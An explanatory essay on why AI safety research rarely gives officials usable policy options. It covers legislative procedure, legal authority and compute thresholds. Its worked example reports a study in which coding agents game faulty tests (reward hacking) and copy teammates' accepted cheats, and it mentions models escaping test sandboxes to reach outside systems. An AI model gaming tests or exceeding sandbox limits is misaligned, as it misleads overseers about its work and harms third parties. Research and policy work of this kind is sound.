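# Mismatches between what AI researchers offer and what government officials can act on

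## How officials decide, and what AI researchers usually bring them

Governments in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union are writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI), and they look to researchers to explain what AI systems can do and how they fail. The two groups often work on different questions. Researchers ask what is true of a system and how certain that is, while officials, meaning anyone in government who prepares or takes decisions, must choose among measures, usually by a deadline set by someone else.

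The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment, contains a typical research conclusion: the science cannot yet support assurances that a general-purpose AI system will not behave harmfully, and policymakers may have to decide before the evidence is clear. A staffer in the US Congress in June 2026 might have until Friday to help their boss take a position on a draft AI law of nearly 270 pages, just released by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. According to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, the draft would let federal law displace state AI laws for three years, which lawyers call preemption. The staffer needs to know which of their own state's laws would be displaced, who would enforce the federal replacement and who back home will be angry. The research conclusion may well be right, but it bears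 only indirectly on those questions. Some staffers have even less to go on. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes people coming to him with only the instruction "my boss wants to do something on AI".

### Who can do what

Legislators decide by voting. In Congress, only members can introduce a bill, and each committee's chair picks the few bills that get a hearing or a committee vote, so one person's lack of interest can end a proposal long before the full chamber debates it.

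Staffers work for a legislator or a committee. They research issues, meet outside groups and help draft bills, typically with lawyers from the chamber's Legislative Counsel office. They can't vote on bills, but they shape what legislators read before voting.

Civil servants advise ministers or the heads of agencies. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, told Transformer that civil servants play a larger part in developing policy under parliamentary government than in the American system, where Congress writes the laws. In the United Kingdom, the ministers they advise also introduce the government's bills.

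A regulator makes and enforces rules under a statute. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* explains that a valid rule from a US agency can be as binding as an act of Congress, but that a court may strike down a rule that exceeds the agency's statutory power. So a regulator who finds a research paper convincing may still have no power to act on it.

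### Three routes to a binding rule

In the United States, both chambers of Congress must pass identical text and send it to the president within the two-year Congress in which a member introduced the bill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress*, the House can pass a bill by simple majority once it has adopted special terms for the debate, while the Senate usually needs 60 of its 100 members to end debate before it can vote. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) reported a wider willingness to regulate but perhaps no quick path to a law. An agency that already has the necessary power can act without Congress. It publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments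 (typically for at least 30 days), responds to them and publishes the final version. The White House's regulatory review office examines significant rules first, and for economically significant ones the agency must show that the benefits justify the costs.

In the United Kingdom, ministers and officials make many of the decisions about a bill before Parliament receives it. According to the government's guide, *Legislative process*, a department bids for a place in the programme for the coming session, which usually lasts about a year. A Cabinet committee compares the bids with the government's priorities and considers whether secondary legislation, meaning rules that a minister makes under an existing act, could be used instead. Policy officials write instructions, lawyers turn them into clauses, and the committee clears the text before a minister introduces it. The Commons and the Lords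 must agree on one version, which becomes an act when it receives Royal Assent. An emergency bill can pass in days, and a large one can take the whole session. According to ICLR's *How is legislation made?*, the minister's department drafts secondary legislation, and a joint parliamentary committee checks that the text stays within the act it is made under.

In the European Union, the Commission, the executive body, makes nearly all proposals for new laws. It publishes each one with an impact assessment, an official estimate of the measure's costs and benefits that a Regulatory Scrutiny Board has examined. The elected Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, can both amend the text, and it becomes law when they agree on the same version. They often reach agreement in informal three-way meetings with the Commission, known as trilogues. More than 85% of laws pass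 by the start of the second reading, according to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, though the first reading has no time limit. A law may also authorise the Commission to supplement or update it later through delegated acts, according to the European Commission's *Adopting EU law*. Either the Parliament or the Council can block such an act by objecting within two months, a period they can extend once, according to the Council of the EU.

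An outsider with an idea therefore needs to first approach a congressional office willing to sponsor a bill, a British policy official whose department has not yet submitted its bid, or a Commission official working on a proposal. All three systems allow later amendments, but by then someone else has framed the measure.

### Newport's eight stages

Formal procedure starts late in the life of a decision. James Newport, who ran a policy-writing competition on AI with the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, describes the longer sequence inside a central government in eight stages:

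1. Identification. Someone notices an issue in the world.
2. Oxygen. Researchers, campaigners or companies draw attention to it with reports, press releases and round tables.
3. Monitoring. Policy officials begin to follow it and discuss whether to take it further.
4. Escalation. They write to senior leaders about it.
5. Steer. The leaders reply that officials should ignore it, keep watching or come back with options.
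6. Advice. Officials write up specific options and recommend one.
7. Decision. The leader chooses.
8. Implementation. Officials draft a law, build a business case or open a consultation.

Newport argues that most AI safety work serves identification and oxygen. He says much of it reviews technical risks and then adds high-level suggestions that avoid the awkward parts of implementation, while the official it might help has 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. He reports great success from going straight to the advice stage, or even to implementation, with finished advice or a drafted law. He reasons that every handover between stages is a chance for someone to misunderstand an idea or lower its priority. He grants that some identification and oxygen must come first, or nobody in government will be ready to engage.

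This is one practitioner's experience, and he offers no count of projects by stage. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) records a discussion among researchers that points the other way. It credits the AI safety community's influence to proposals that policymakers could carry out, such as compulsory red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and it cites the growing number of national AI safety institutes and international summits as evidence of that influence. The two views conflict less than they appear to. The discussion's main example of usable work is a set of evaluation frameworks from the UK AI Safety Institute, which is a government body, so the researchers who produced them already worked in government. A government can also found an institute or host a summit without taking the harder step of imposing a duty on any company.

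### The parts of an actionable option

The work that Newport finds missing would set out actionable options, specifying who would do what, under which authority, at what cost, with what means of enforcement and by when. Official templates encourage this. The *Policy Paper Template* from the Army War College, the US Army's school for senior officers, calls for short, direct statements of the specific action the recipient should take, and limits the background to what that reader needs.

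*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Senate negotiators wanted the federal government to have the power to block unsafe AI models. "Companies should not release unsafe models" is a goal. To turn it into an option, someone has to name the department that would do the blocking (the actor) and say whether it could forbid a release or only delay it (the action). A statute has to give the department that power (the authority). Testers need salaries, and companies lose time while they wait (the cost). The department must also learn of a release before it happens, be able to prove in court that a company broke the rule, and have a penalty to impose (enforcement). Finally, the option needs a date on which the duty begins, which is one of the first things companies will want to know.

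A US agency must cite its legal authority when it proposes a rule, and the European Commission publishes a cost estimate with its proposals. If a researcher's proposal lacks a legal basis or a cost estimate, an official has to supply what is missing or find someone who will. An official who has only two days may choose a different proposal instead.

### What researchers produce, and why

Researchers seldom write in this form, because the institutions that judge their work ask for something else. They often produce lists of open problems instead. For *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They state that the result is "not a policy document", but they include a note that sorts the priorities by policy area. Under biological and chemical security, the note calls for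 studies of how far a model increases an attacker's abilities, paired with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. An official drafting a rule would want such a threshold, but researchers have yet to establish it. The list is more useful to an official who funds research, who could use it almost as it stands. Informing research funding is one of its stated purposes.

Similarly, a test result shows what a particular model did under particular conditions, but not how bad a score must be before anyone has to act. Researchers also often produce scenarios, which may cover decades, while members of the House face voters every two years.

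Researchers also produce enormous numbers of papers. *The Policy Deficit in AI x Social-Emotional Learning Research* (Tran, Liu and Nguyen, 2026) reviewed 65 peer-reviewed papers on AI in teaching that helps learners manage emotions and relationships, and found no policy implications in 47 of them (72%). Half of the remaining 18 made a single policy claim each, and few papers gave detailed recommendations to a named actor. How much a paper engaged with policy also varied with where it was published. Tran and colleagues take this as a sign that academic incentives favour technical innovation over questions of governance, but it could also be that authors who care about policy choose different journals. The review covers a small area of education research, so its findings may not apply to research on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time.

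*Sci2Pol* (2025) reports a much larger but older count, from a study that matched 18.3 million publications from 2010 to 2019 with a global database of policy documents. Those documents cited 3.9% of the publications overall, 12.34% of those in the social sciences and humanities, and 0.93% of those in mathematics and computer science. Plenty of computer science has no bearing on policy, and the period ends before the release of ChatGPT, so the last figure is a poor guide to how officials treat AI safety papers today. The study's comparison of publication types is more useful. Policy documents cited 8.2% of review papers, which bring existing findings together, and 4.4% of ordinary articles.

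Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, observes that AI researchers get less prestige for that kind of writing, including surveys and meta-analyses, than for new findings. NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, drew over 25,000 submissions in 2025, yet there was still minimal evidence on questions as basic as what people use these models for. Bommasani also expects little from plain-language summaries of papers. A language model can produce one on demand, and he thinks a summary is no substitute for a policy brief that applies the evidence to a particular policy context.

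### The "two communities" account

Nathan Caplan gave this pattern its best-known explanation in 1979. He argued that researchers and policymakers form two communities with different values, rewards and time scales. An academic can spend years on a question and earns standing by publishing the answer, while an official has short deadlines and has to work around other people's decisions and the electoral calendar. As *Knowledge in process?* summarises Caplan's view, the remedy is for researchers to frame results to fit the policymaker's world, and for policymakers to help set research agendas and design studies.

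Some recent evidence on AI fits this account. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed reports from AI committees in 18 US states and compared the risks in them with a catalogue that other scholars had compiled from the research literature. The committees gave more weight to benefits than to risks. They often treated risks cursorily, and the risks they covered only partly matched the catalogue. They also tended to consider risks one at a time, whereas researchers stress how a technology and its social setting interact. So the two groups differ partly in what they think matters, as well as in how they write it down.

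The standard objection is that Caplan separates the two communities too sharply. Newman, Cherney and Head (2015), in *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research?*, drew on a survey of more than 2,000 Australian policy officials and 126 interviews with public servants. They found that officials' contact with academia varied, and that some valued and used research far more than others. Newman, in *Revisiting The 'Two Communities' Metaphor of Research Utilisation*, reports that a sizeable minority of officials use research. Both findings rely on self-reports, and officials can easily claim to use research when they don't, so the true share may be lower.

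Newman and colleagues also point out that the picture of two communities leaves out a division within government, between the political side and the administrative side. This division matters a good deal for anyone bringing an AI proposal to government. A British civil servant may fully accept the evidence on a risk, but the Cabinet may still give the place in the legislative programme to a different bill.

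## From a research finding to an option someone can choose

Policy analysts have a routine for getting from a problem to a recommendation, and an adviser can apply it to a single research paper. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as work for a client. The analyst defines the problem, draws up alternative measures and weighs them against stated criteria, including whether they are politically feasible and whether anyone has the capacity to carry them out. For a finding about an AI system, the routine has five steps.

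The adviser begins by stating who is harmed, how badly and how often. A test result such as "the model cheats on coding tests" isn't yet a harm. It becomes one if, say, a hospital installs software that passed its checks but doesn't work.

The government next chooses a lever, the kind of pressure or help it will apply. A disclosure rule makes companies publish or report something, and a testing rule makes them measure how a model behaves. Licensing forbids an activity until a regulator permits it. Liability lets people who suffer harm sue for compensation. Procurement lets a government set conditions on what it buys, and funding lets it pay for work that nobody else would.

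The third step is naming the actor, and Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) built a method around it in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*. They showed laypeople short stories about harms from generative AI in the news media, and asked who could prevent each harm and what they should do. After merging duplicates and removing answers that couldn't become policy, the researchers had 228 pairs of an actor and an action, covering ten kinds of harm. A second group rated how far they agreed with each pair and how much priority it deserved, and a language model turned the results into one-page fact sheets. But the researchers also merged "Congress" and "Federal Government" into "Government", which removed a distinction an official needs, because Congress and an agency have different powers.

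Fourth, the adviser compares each measure with doing nothing. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) reviews the formal version of this comparison that economists use. Let W(d) be the welfare that a policy d would produce, with doing nothing counted as one of the policies. Let d\* be the best policy available and d̂ the policy that a researcher recommends based on a study. The study's regret is the average value of W(d\*) − W(d̂), or the average welfare lost when the recommended policy isn't the best one. Researchers can choose their sample and measurements to keep regret low even in the worst case they consider possible. But calculating regret requires a figure for welfare, which an experiment doesn't provide if it only counts how often a model misbehaves.

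The last step is to recommend one option and explain why the others lost.

### A worked example

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether AI agents pick up cheating from one another. Vaid gave coding agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so that every correct solution failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code around the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Some agents made the faulty test pass anyway, for example with code that returned whatever answer the test expected. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent exploits a flaw in the grading to earn a passing score.

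Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' work, marked accepted or rejected. Ninety-four percent of agents who saw a cheat marked accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too.

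The finding has limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the 17 experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

A summary for policymakers in the usual style might read:

> Unsafe behaviour can spread among AI agents that share their work. Policymakers should be aware of this emerging risk. Researchers still need to study how often this spread occurs in deployed systems and whether it extends beyond programming.

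The last sentence follows Vaid's list of open questions. All of this is accurate, but an official can do little with it.

Vaid's paper goes further. It suggests that evaluations of frontier models should let agents see other agents' graded work, and that a system should mark code as accepted only after the code passes hidden tests. These are measures, so the paper reaches the second step. But a minister can't instruct "a system". Someone still has to say whether the developer, the company running the agents or the customer must arrange the hidden tests.

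Suppose the adviser is writing for a British technology minister. If the minister does nothing, companies will still take some steps themselves. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic then searched its own test records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. It encouraged other labs to carry out similar reviews. These incidents were break-ins, so they are not evidence that copied cheating is causing real-world harm. They do suggest that, without a new rule, companies will look for problems and publish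 them when they choose to. Companies that sell coding agents also have a commercial reason to stop those agents from handing over broken code.

The minister's first option is for the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) to add team tests, in which agents see each other's graded work, to its evaluations of new frontier models and report within six months. The institute could start from the design of Vaid's experiments. The drawbacks are that a developer could refuse access unless some law obliges it to cooperate, and that the minister still couldn't infer from a high rate of cheating on coding puzzles how much damage to expect. Unlike a general request for more research, this option specifies who will do the work and by when, and the minister can settle in advance what result would justify a stronger measure.

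Under a second option, departments that buy coding agents would require suppliers to run hidden tests before marking any work as accepted, and to let an auditor reverse an acceptance. Some evidence supports the audit. In one experiment, a one-line note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Most agents still cheated, though, and Vaid proposed hidden tests without trying them. Rejected cheats can spread too, so the contract might also have to keep them out of the shared record, and Vaid leaves open whether that would work. The requirement would apply only to companies that sell to the government.

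The third option is to require developers of frontier models, by law, to tell a regulator when agents in real use copy one another's violations. Over time, these disclosures could show how often the problem arises outside the laboratory, which Vaid's experiments can't. This is also the slowest option, because someone has to define a reportable incident and Parliament has to pass the law. Companies can also report only the incidents they find. After scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic discovered that it had missed a set in which Claude also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident.

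An adviser might recommend running the team tests now, adding the procurement condition to any contracts about to be signed, and holding back the disclosure law until the tests show a problem beyond coding. The government could easily drop the tests and the condition if newer models turned out to behave like Claude Opus 5.5. Another adviser could reasonably prefer disclosure, arguing that laboratory tests will never show how common the problem is in practice, and the minister could accept or refuse either proposal.

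### Where published papers stop

The education review by Tran and colleagues gives some evidence of how far researchers usually get. Only 18 of its 65 papers (28%) had any policy implications. The reviewers searched two databases, kept only empirical papers, and sorted every policy claim by who should act, what they should do, why, when and where, and how firmly the author stated it.

The 18 papers contained only 31 claims. Fifteen mentioned policymakers explicitly, four gave no clear actor, and 12 grouped officials with other people, such as teachers and curriculum designers, without making clear who should do what. Very few specified when or where the advice applied. Yet 24 of the 31 were worded as obligations, using terms such as "must" or "need to".

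Policy implications appeared in 5.1% of the papers that developed, evaluated or experimented with a system, but in four of the five surveys and six of the seven qualitative studies. They appeared in 45.7% of journal papers and 3.3% of conference papers. Much AI safety research is experimental and published at conferences, so its share could be even lower than 28%, though many AI safety researchers hope to influence governments, which may raise it. We can't tell from the education percentages which effect is stronger. The method used to sort the education papers would transfer more easily, and a similar count of AI safety papers would be worth doing.

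Economists recommend policies much more often. Opocher found at least one policy recommendation in 321 of 471 empirical papers (68%) published in American Economic Association journals from 2015 to 2025, so academic publishing doesn't prevent researchers from making recommendations. But economists often study something a government could do, such as introducing a minimum wage or providing free health insurance, which makes it easier to turn their results into recommendations. Vaid's experiment with the audit line comes close to this kind of study, unlike an experiment that only measures how often models cheat.

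### Officials stop short too

Migineishvili and colleagues compared 18 state AI committee reports with the research documents in the AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 700 risks from 65 documents into 24 categories. For each category, they calculated the share of research documents and the share of committee reports that mentioned it. The two distributions differed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.015), although the shares were close for some risks.

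| Risk | Research documents | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 61% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 33% | 50% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
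| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 3% | 0% |

The top row is the most striking for AI safety because none of the reports addressed the field's central worry. The bottom row covers Vaid's subject, which was nearly absent from the research documents too, so a state official who read all 65 would have learned little about it.

The committees' recommendations were often as vague as those officials complain about in research papers. Georgia's committee urged the legislature to keep monitoring and updating state law, without saying which laws or how. Another report advised its state to "enact legal protections against misuse of AI". Connecticut's working group recommended a permanent advisory committee. People inside government had set up the committees to advise on policy, but many of the reports still ended with a version of "more research is needed", so being close to government evidently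 isn't enough to produce options that officials can act on.

This comparison is more relevant to AI safety than the education review, because the repository includes the risks that safety researchers study. But it is uneven, because the research documents were included for cataloguing risks and so naturally mention more of them, and a passing mention counted as much as a chapter. State committees also have little to do with weapons policy, which may explain part of the gap on mass harm. The dated reports run only from 2020 to 2025, so newer committees may have different concerns.

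### The Swift Centre competition

In February 2026 the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting invited people to enter a competition to practise the steps that these papers and reports leave out. James Newport ran it as an alternative to the policy papers he criticises for avoiding implementation. The centre's forecasters supplied five forecasts about the next 18 to 24 months, covering autonomous AI agents, jobs in British finance and IT, a possible AI market bubble, autonomous weapons and AI-assisted biological threats.

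Entrants chose one forecast and wrote advice for a political leader, using a four-page template similar to what leaders receive from their own officials. They had to give the background, set out up to three options, explain the risks, costs and implementation of each, and recommend one. Doing nothing could be one of the options.

Newport starts from forecasts because he thinks policy comes down to two predictions: what is likely to happen, and how far a measure would change that likelihood. In *Bridging the Gap on AI Safety Policy*, his account of the competition, he complains that policy reports rarely make either one explicit. For the coding agents, an adviser would have to estimate the chance that copied cheating causes a serious failure in a government system within two years, first without hidden tests and then with them. Vaid's paper gives neither number, so the adviser would have to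 guess, but stating the guesses as numbers would let a colleague challenge them.

The competition drew 29 submissions, which the centre published on an open dashboard. Judges with backgrounds in energy, national security, the military, international affairs and AI policy graded them. The papers Newport picked out included one on India's exposure to a crash in the AI chip market and one on British doctrine for autonomous weapons. He planned to help the highest-rated entrants reach decision makers, but he did not report that any of the papers had influenced a decision.

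The competition shows that people outside government will write in this form when someone gives them a template and a deadline. It can't show that the form persuades anyone, because nobody showed the same officials ordinary reports on the same forecasts. Newport thinks a think tank's influence often depends on its closeness to the people in power rather than on the quality of its reports. If he's right, a better template will have a limited effect.

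### What analysts look for in a proposal

Carvão and colleagues built a tool for comparing the many AI bills and rules that analysts have to read. They interviewed 24 experts, six of whom worked or had recently worked in government, and collected 91 model policies. From these they wrote scoring criteria for five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Their software compares passages of a proposal with the definition of each criterion and scores how close they are in meaning.

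Testing requirements carry the most weight under safety and security, at 25%. Incident reporting, cybersecurity and human oversight carry 15% each. Whistleblower protection, outside audits and protection from physical or personal harm carry 10% each. These weights are partly a judgement. Incident reporting took up little space in the model policies, for example, but the experts backed it strongly.

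The tool measures what a proposal is about, not whether it would work. It can't tell whether a passage imposes a duty or grants an exemption from it, so a clause excusing small companies from testing could raise a bill's score for testing. The experts pointed out a larger gap by warning that a policy's effect depends on funding, enforcement and years of implementation. One wanted a line for enforcement in every set of criteria. The minister's testing and disclosure options would each match a line under safety and security, but no line there covers whether the institute has the staff to run the tests or whether anyone at the regulator would read the reports.

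### The case for leaving research alone

There is a good argument that researchers shouldn't have to do any of this. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, argue that fast publication and weak scientific standards are reducing policymakers' power to govern AI. They want researchers to register their plans in advance, run studies with more statistical power and publish negative results. If they are right, a researcher with a month to spare might help officials more by repeating an experiment than by drafting options from it. Vaid registered all 17 experiments in advance, and an adviser deciding how much to trust the 94% figure may value that more than a page of recommendations.

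Pressure to be useful can also lead researchers to promise policy advice without giving any. Tran and colleagues found papers that promised policy implications in a required impact statement or an introduction and then gave none. Two papers had a dedicated policy section of the kind some journals require, and one of those sections offered no policy guidance. Tran and colleagues still want journals to require such sections, with reviewers checking that the advice is specific and feasible. Their evidence suggests that without those checks, a requirement would mostly add sections that lack policy guidance.

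Researchers in a young field may not know enough to fill in every step. Tran and colleagues concede that few papers on their own subject have the evidence to specify when and where a recommendation applies. Carvão and colleagues write that policy analysis in general assumes a well-defined problem, stable causes and identifiable alternatives, and they think AI changes too fast to meet those conditions. A researcher who has to produce a complete option anyway may end up presenting a guess as a precise rule.

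Naming a problem can also shape policy, even without a recommendation. Singapore organised the meeting behind the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* to drive public and private investment in safety research, and a list of problems suits that purpose. The effect can take years. Vaid's definition of reward hacking comes partly from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, and a minister could have done very little with the idea then. Other researchers later built the set of faulty-test problems that Vaid used to measure the behaviour, and a government institute could now base its own tests on those problems. Someone still has to write the options, but it doesn't have to be the person who ran the experiments.

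## Finding the legal authority for a measure

Whoever writes the options has to say what legal power each one rests on. Officials often ask about this before evidence or cost, because a court can strike down a duty that no statute supports, however good the science behind it. Checking the statute is also usually quicker than estimating costs, so it makes sense to do it first.

Some measures need only regulation, where an agency writes a rule under an existing statute. Others need legislation, because no statute yet gives anyone the power. Officials look for a legal hook, which is an existing law, power or pending bill they can attach the measure to. Of the British minister's options on copied cheating, the disclosure duty needs a new law, but the hidden-test condition doesn't, because departments already decide what goes into their contracts.

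LawAI's *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from a legal think tank, similarly divides the field's concrete proposals into those that use existing authorities, laws or institutions and those that need new ones, such as a licensing regime or a treaty.

### What Loper Bright changed

Statutes are often vague. From 1984, US courts followed a doctrine called Chevron deference, under which they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if the judges would have chosen another.

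The Supreme Court ended this in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Herring fishing companies had objected to a rule that made them pay for the observers they had to carry on their boats, when the fisheries statute did not clearly specify who should pay. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still give weight to an agency's expertise, but they no longer have to accept its reading. Congress can still give an agency discretion openly, for example by telling it to set "appropriate" limits. A court then checks that the agency stayed within that grant and reasoned properly.

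Most of the statutes an agency might use to regulate AI are older than the technology. For example, if a statute lets a regulator examine the "services" that a bank buys, it may be unclear whether that covers an AI model that the bank's supplier rents from a third company. Before 2024, the agency could adopt a reasonable reading that covered the model and expect the courts to defer to it. Now its lawyers have to predict which reading a judge will think is best, so they have more reason to advise against a reading that strains the text. For the same reason, anyone helping to draft a new AI bill has more reason to spell out what the agency may decide.

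### Two examples from the Senate banking committee

Serena Booth, a computer scientist, spent a fellowship advising Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee. In *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate*, Booth calls it a common misconception that nobody meaningfully regulates AI. American statutes are generally technology-agnostic, so they apply to a decision whether a clerk or a neural network made it.

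Booth's example is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which Congress passed to widen women's access to financial services. It requires a lender that refuses a loan or offers a worse interest rate to explain why. The act never mentions AI, but Booth concludes that it effectively rules out decision systems based on deep learning, because a lender can't readily explain what they do. That conclusion may be too strong, since the act requires reasons rather than a particular kind of software, and some companies sell tools that they say can extract reasons from a complex model. AI researchers can study whether those reasons are accurate, and a regulator could use their findings under existing law.

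In the other example, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees much of the mortgage market, lacks the authority to examine and regulate the technology companies that supply the businesses it oversees. Banks and mortgage companies increasingly rely on such suppliers for cloud computing and for AI models such as ChatGPT. Five of the seven federal financial regulators already have this power, known as third-party vendor authority. Booth proposes giving it to the agency as well.

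A staffer asked to "regulate AI in finance" has to work out which of seven regulators should act, on what activity, and whether an older law already covers it. Booth's request names the agency and the missing power. Five other regulators already hold that power, so drafters can copy existing text, and opponents can look at how those regulators have used the power. Congress would still have to pass the amendment, and Booth doesn't estimate what extra examiners would cost or show that a supplier's AI has harmed anyone with a mortgage.

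Not every proposal can be this simple. Booth's own list includes a new data protection agency, or a data protection bureau inside the Federal Trade Commission, which would be much harder to get through Congress. Researchers who worry about the most capable models are dealing with new risks, so there may be no neighbouring agency whose powers Congress could copy. They also need a way to define which models a duty covers, and many of them chose a numerical threshold.

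### How a count of operations became law

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Developers commonly estimate the total with a short formula:

C = 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two are needed for the model to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition), and about four more for the training program to work out how to adjust the parameter.

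A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes

C = 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is close to the computation used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in 2024. That model would have been subject to the extra duties in the European Union's AI Act, since it is well above the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but not to the reporting duty in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since it is well below the order's threshold of 10²⁶.

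The figure can also be checked from outside, because a cloud company can count the hours its chips have run without seeing the developer's data or the model's design. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations would take about 53,000 chips a week, and real training runs need more chips because they rarely reach their rated speed.

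The 2023 order required companies to tell the government about any current or planned training run above 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights, meaning its trained parameters, and share the results of red-teaming. A president usually needs a statute to impose such duties on private companies. Congress hadn't passed one on frontier models, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center describes as a Cold War-era law for ensuring the nation's defence.

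The legal basis was a power to survey industry. Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024) reports that the order directed the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to conduct a mandatory survey of the industrial base for advanced AI. According to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the rule the bureau proposed in September 2024 would have required quarterly reports and answers to the bureau's questions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

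The EU's compute threshold is set in legislation. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The notice is due within two weeks of the provider meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The Commission reasons in its guidelines that a large training run takes so much planning that a company will know beforehand that it will meet the threshold.

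The measure appeals to lawyers in large part because a company can work out whether a duty applies before it spends the money. A court can also check the arithmetic afterwards. A developer might tune a model to score badly on a particular test without making it much less capable, but it can't easily cut the computation in a given method without weakening the model. Heim and Koessler add that more computation costs more, so a high threshold mostly exempts small companies. They compare it with the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. The platform and the regulator can both count users, even though harm doesn't begin at exactly 45 million.

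Even this count can be disputed. The AI Act's recitals include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data in the total, while Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. They estimated that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much computation as the main run, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. A main run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but adding 14% puts it just over. Those percentages date from 2024, before developers began using large amounts of computation for reinforcement learning after the main run, so the choice of definition probably matters more now.

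### A poor proxy for risk

Many researchers dislike the measure. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She writes that no government that adopted a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations justified that figure over a higher or lower one. Larger models produce more toxic text and leak more private data, but researchers see both effects in models far below either threshold. Developers can also improve a model without training it for longer, by cleaning the data, refining the training method or using more computation when the model answers a question.

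Hooker's evidence includes a public leaderboard on which models with fewer than 13 billion parameters increasingly beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, for example, easily outperforms Falcon 180B. But parameters are only one factor in C = 6ND, and a small model can use a lot of computation if it is trained on enough text. Llama-3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10²³ operations. That is more than the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM used on its 366 billion tokens (3.9 × 10²³). Falcon, however, was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about five times as many as Llama-3 8B. So the example supports Hooker even when we count operations instead of parameters.

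Heim and Koessler concede much of this. Training computation correlates with a model's prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these links is perfect, so they call the measure a "very crude proxy" for risk. They defend the threshold as an initial filter to pick out models for notification and closer testing. The test results would then determine which safeguards a developer needs. They think Hooker misses this function and misdescribes the laws, which mostly use the thresholds in this way.

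I.e., the two sides mostly agree about the science and disagree about how much error a first filter can tolerate.

Defending the threshold as a first filter works well for harmless models above it, because later tests can clear them, but less well for dangerous models below it, because nobody is obliged to look at them again.

The EU can partly address this problem because the Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model that took about 10²⁴ operations to train. The 2023 American order addressed the same problem by setting a second, lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which ESM3 would have exceeded.

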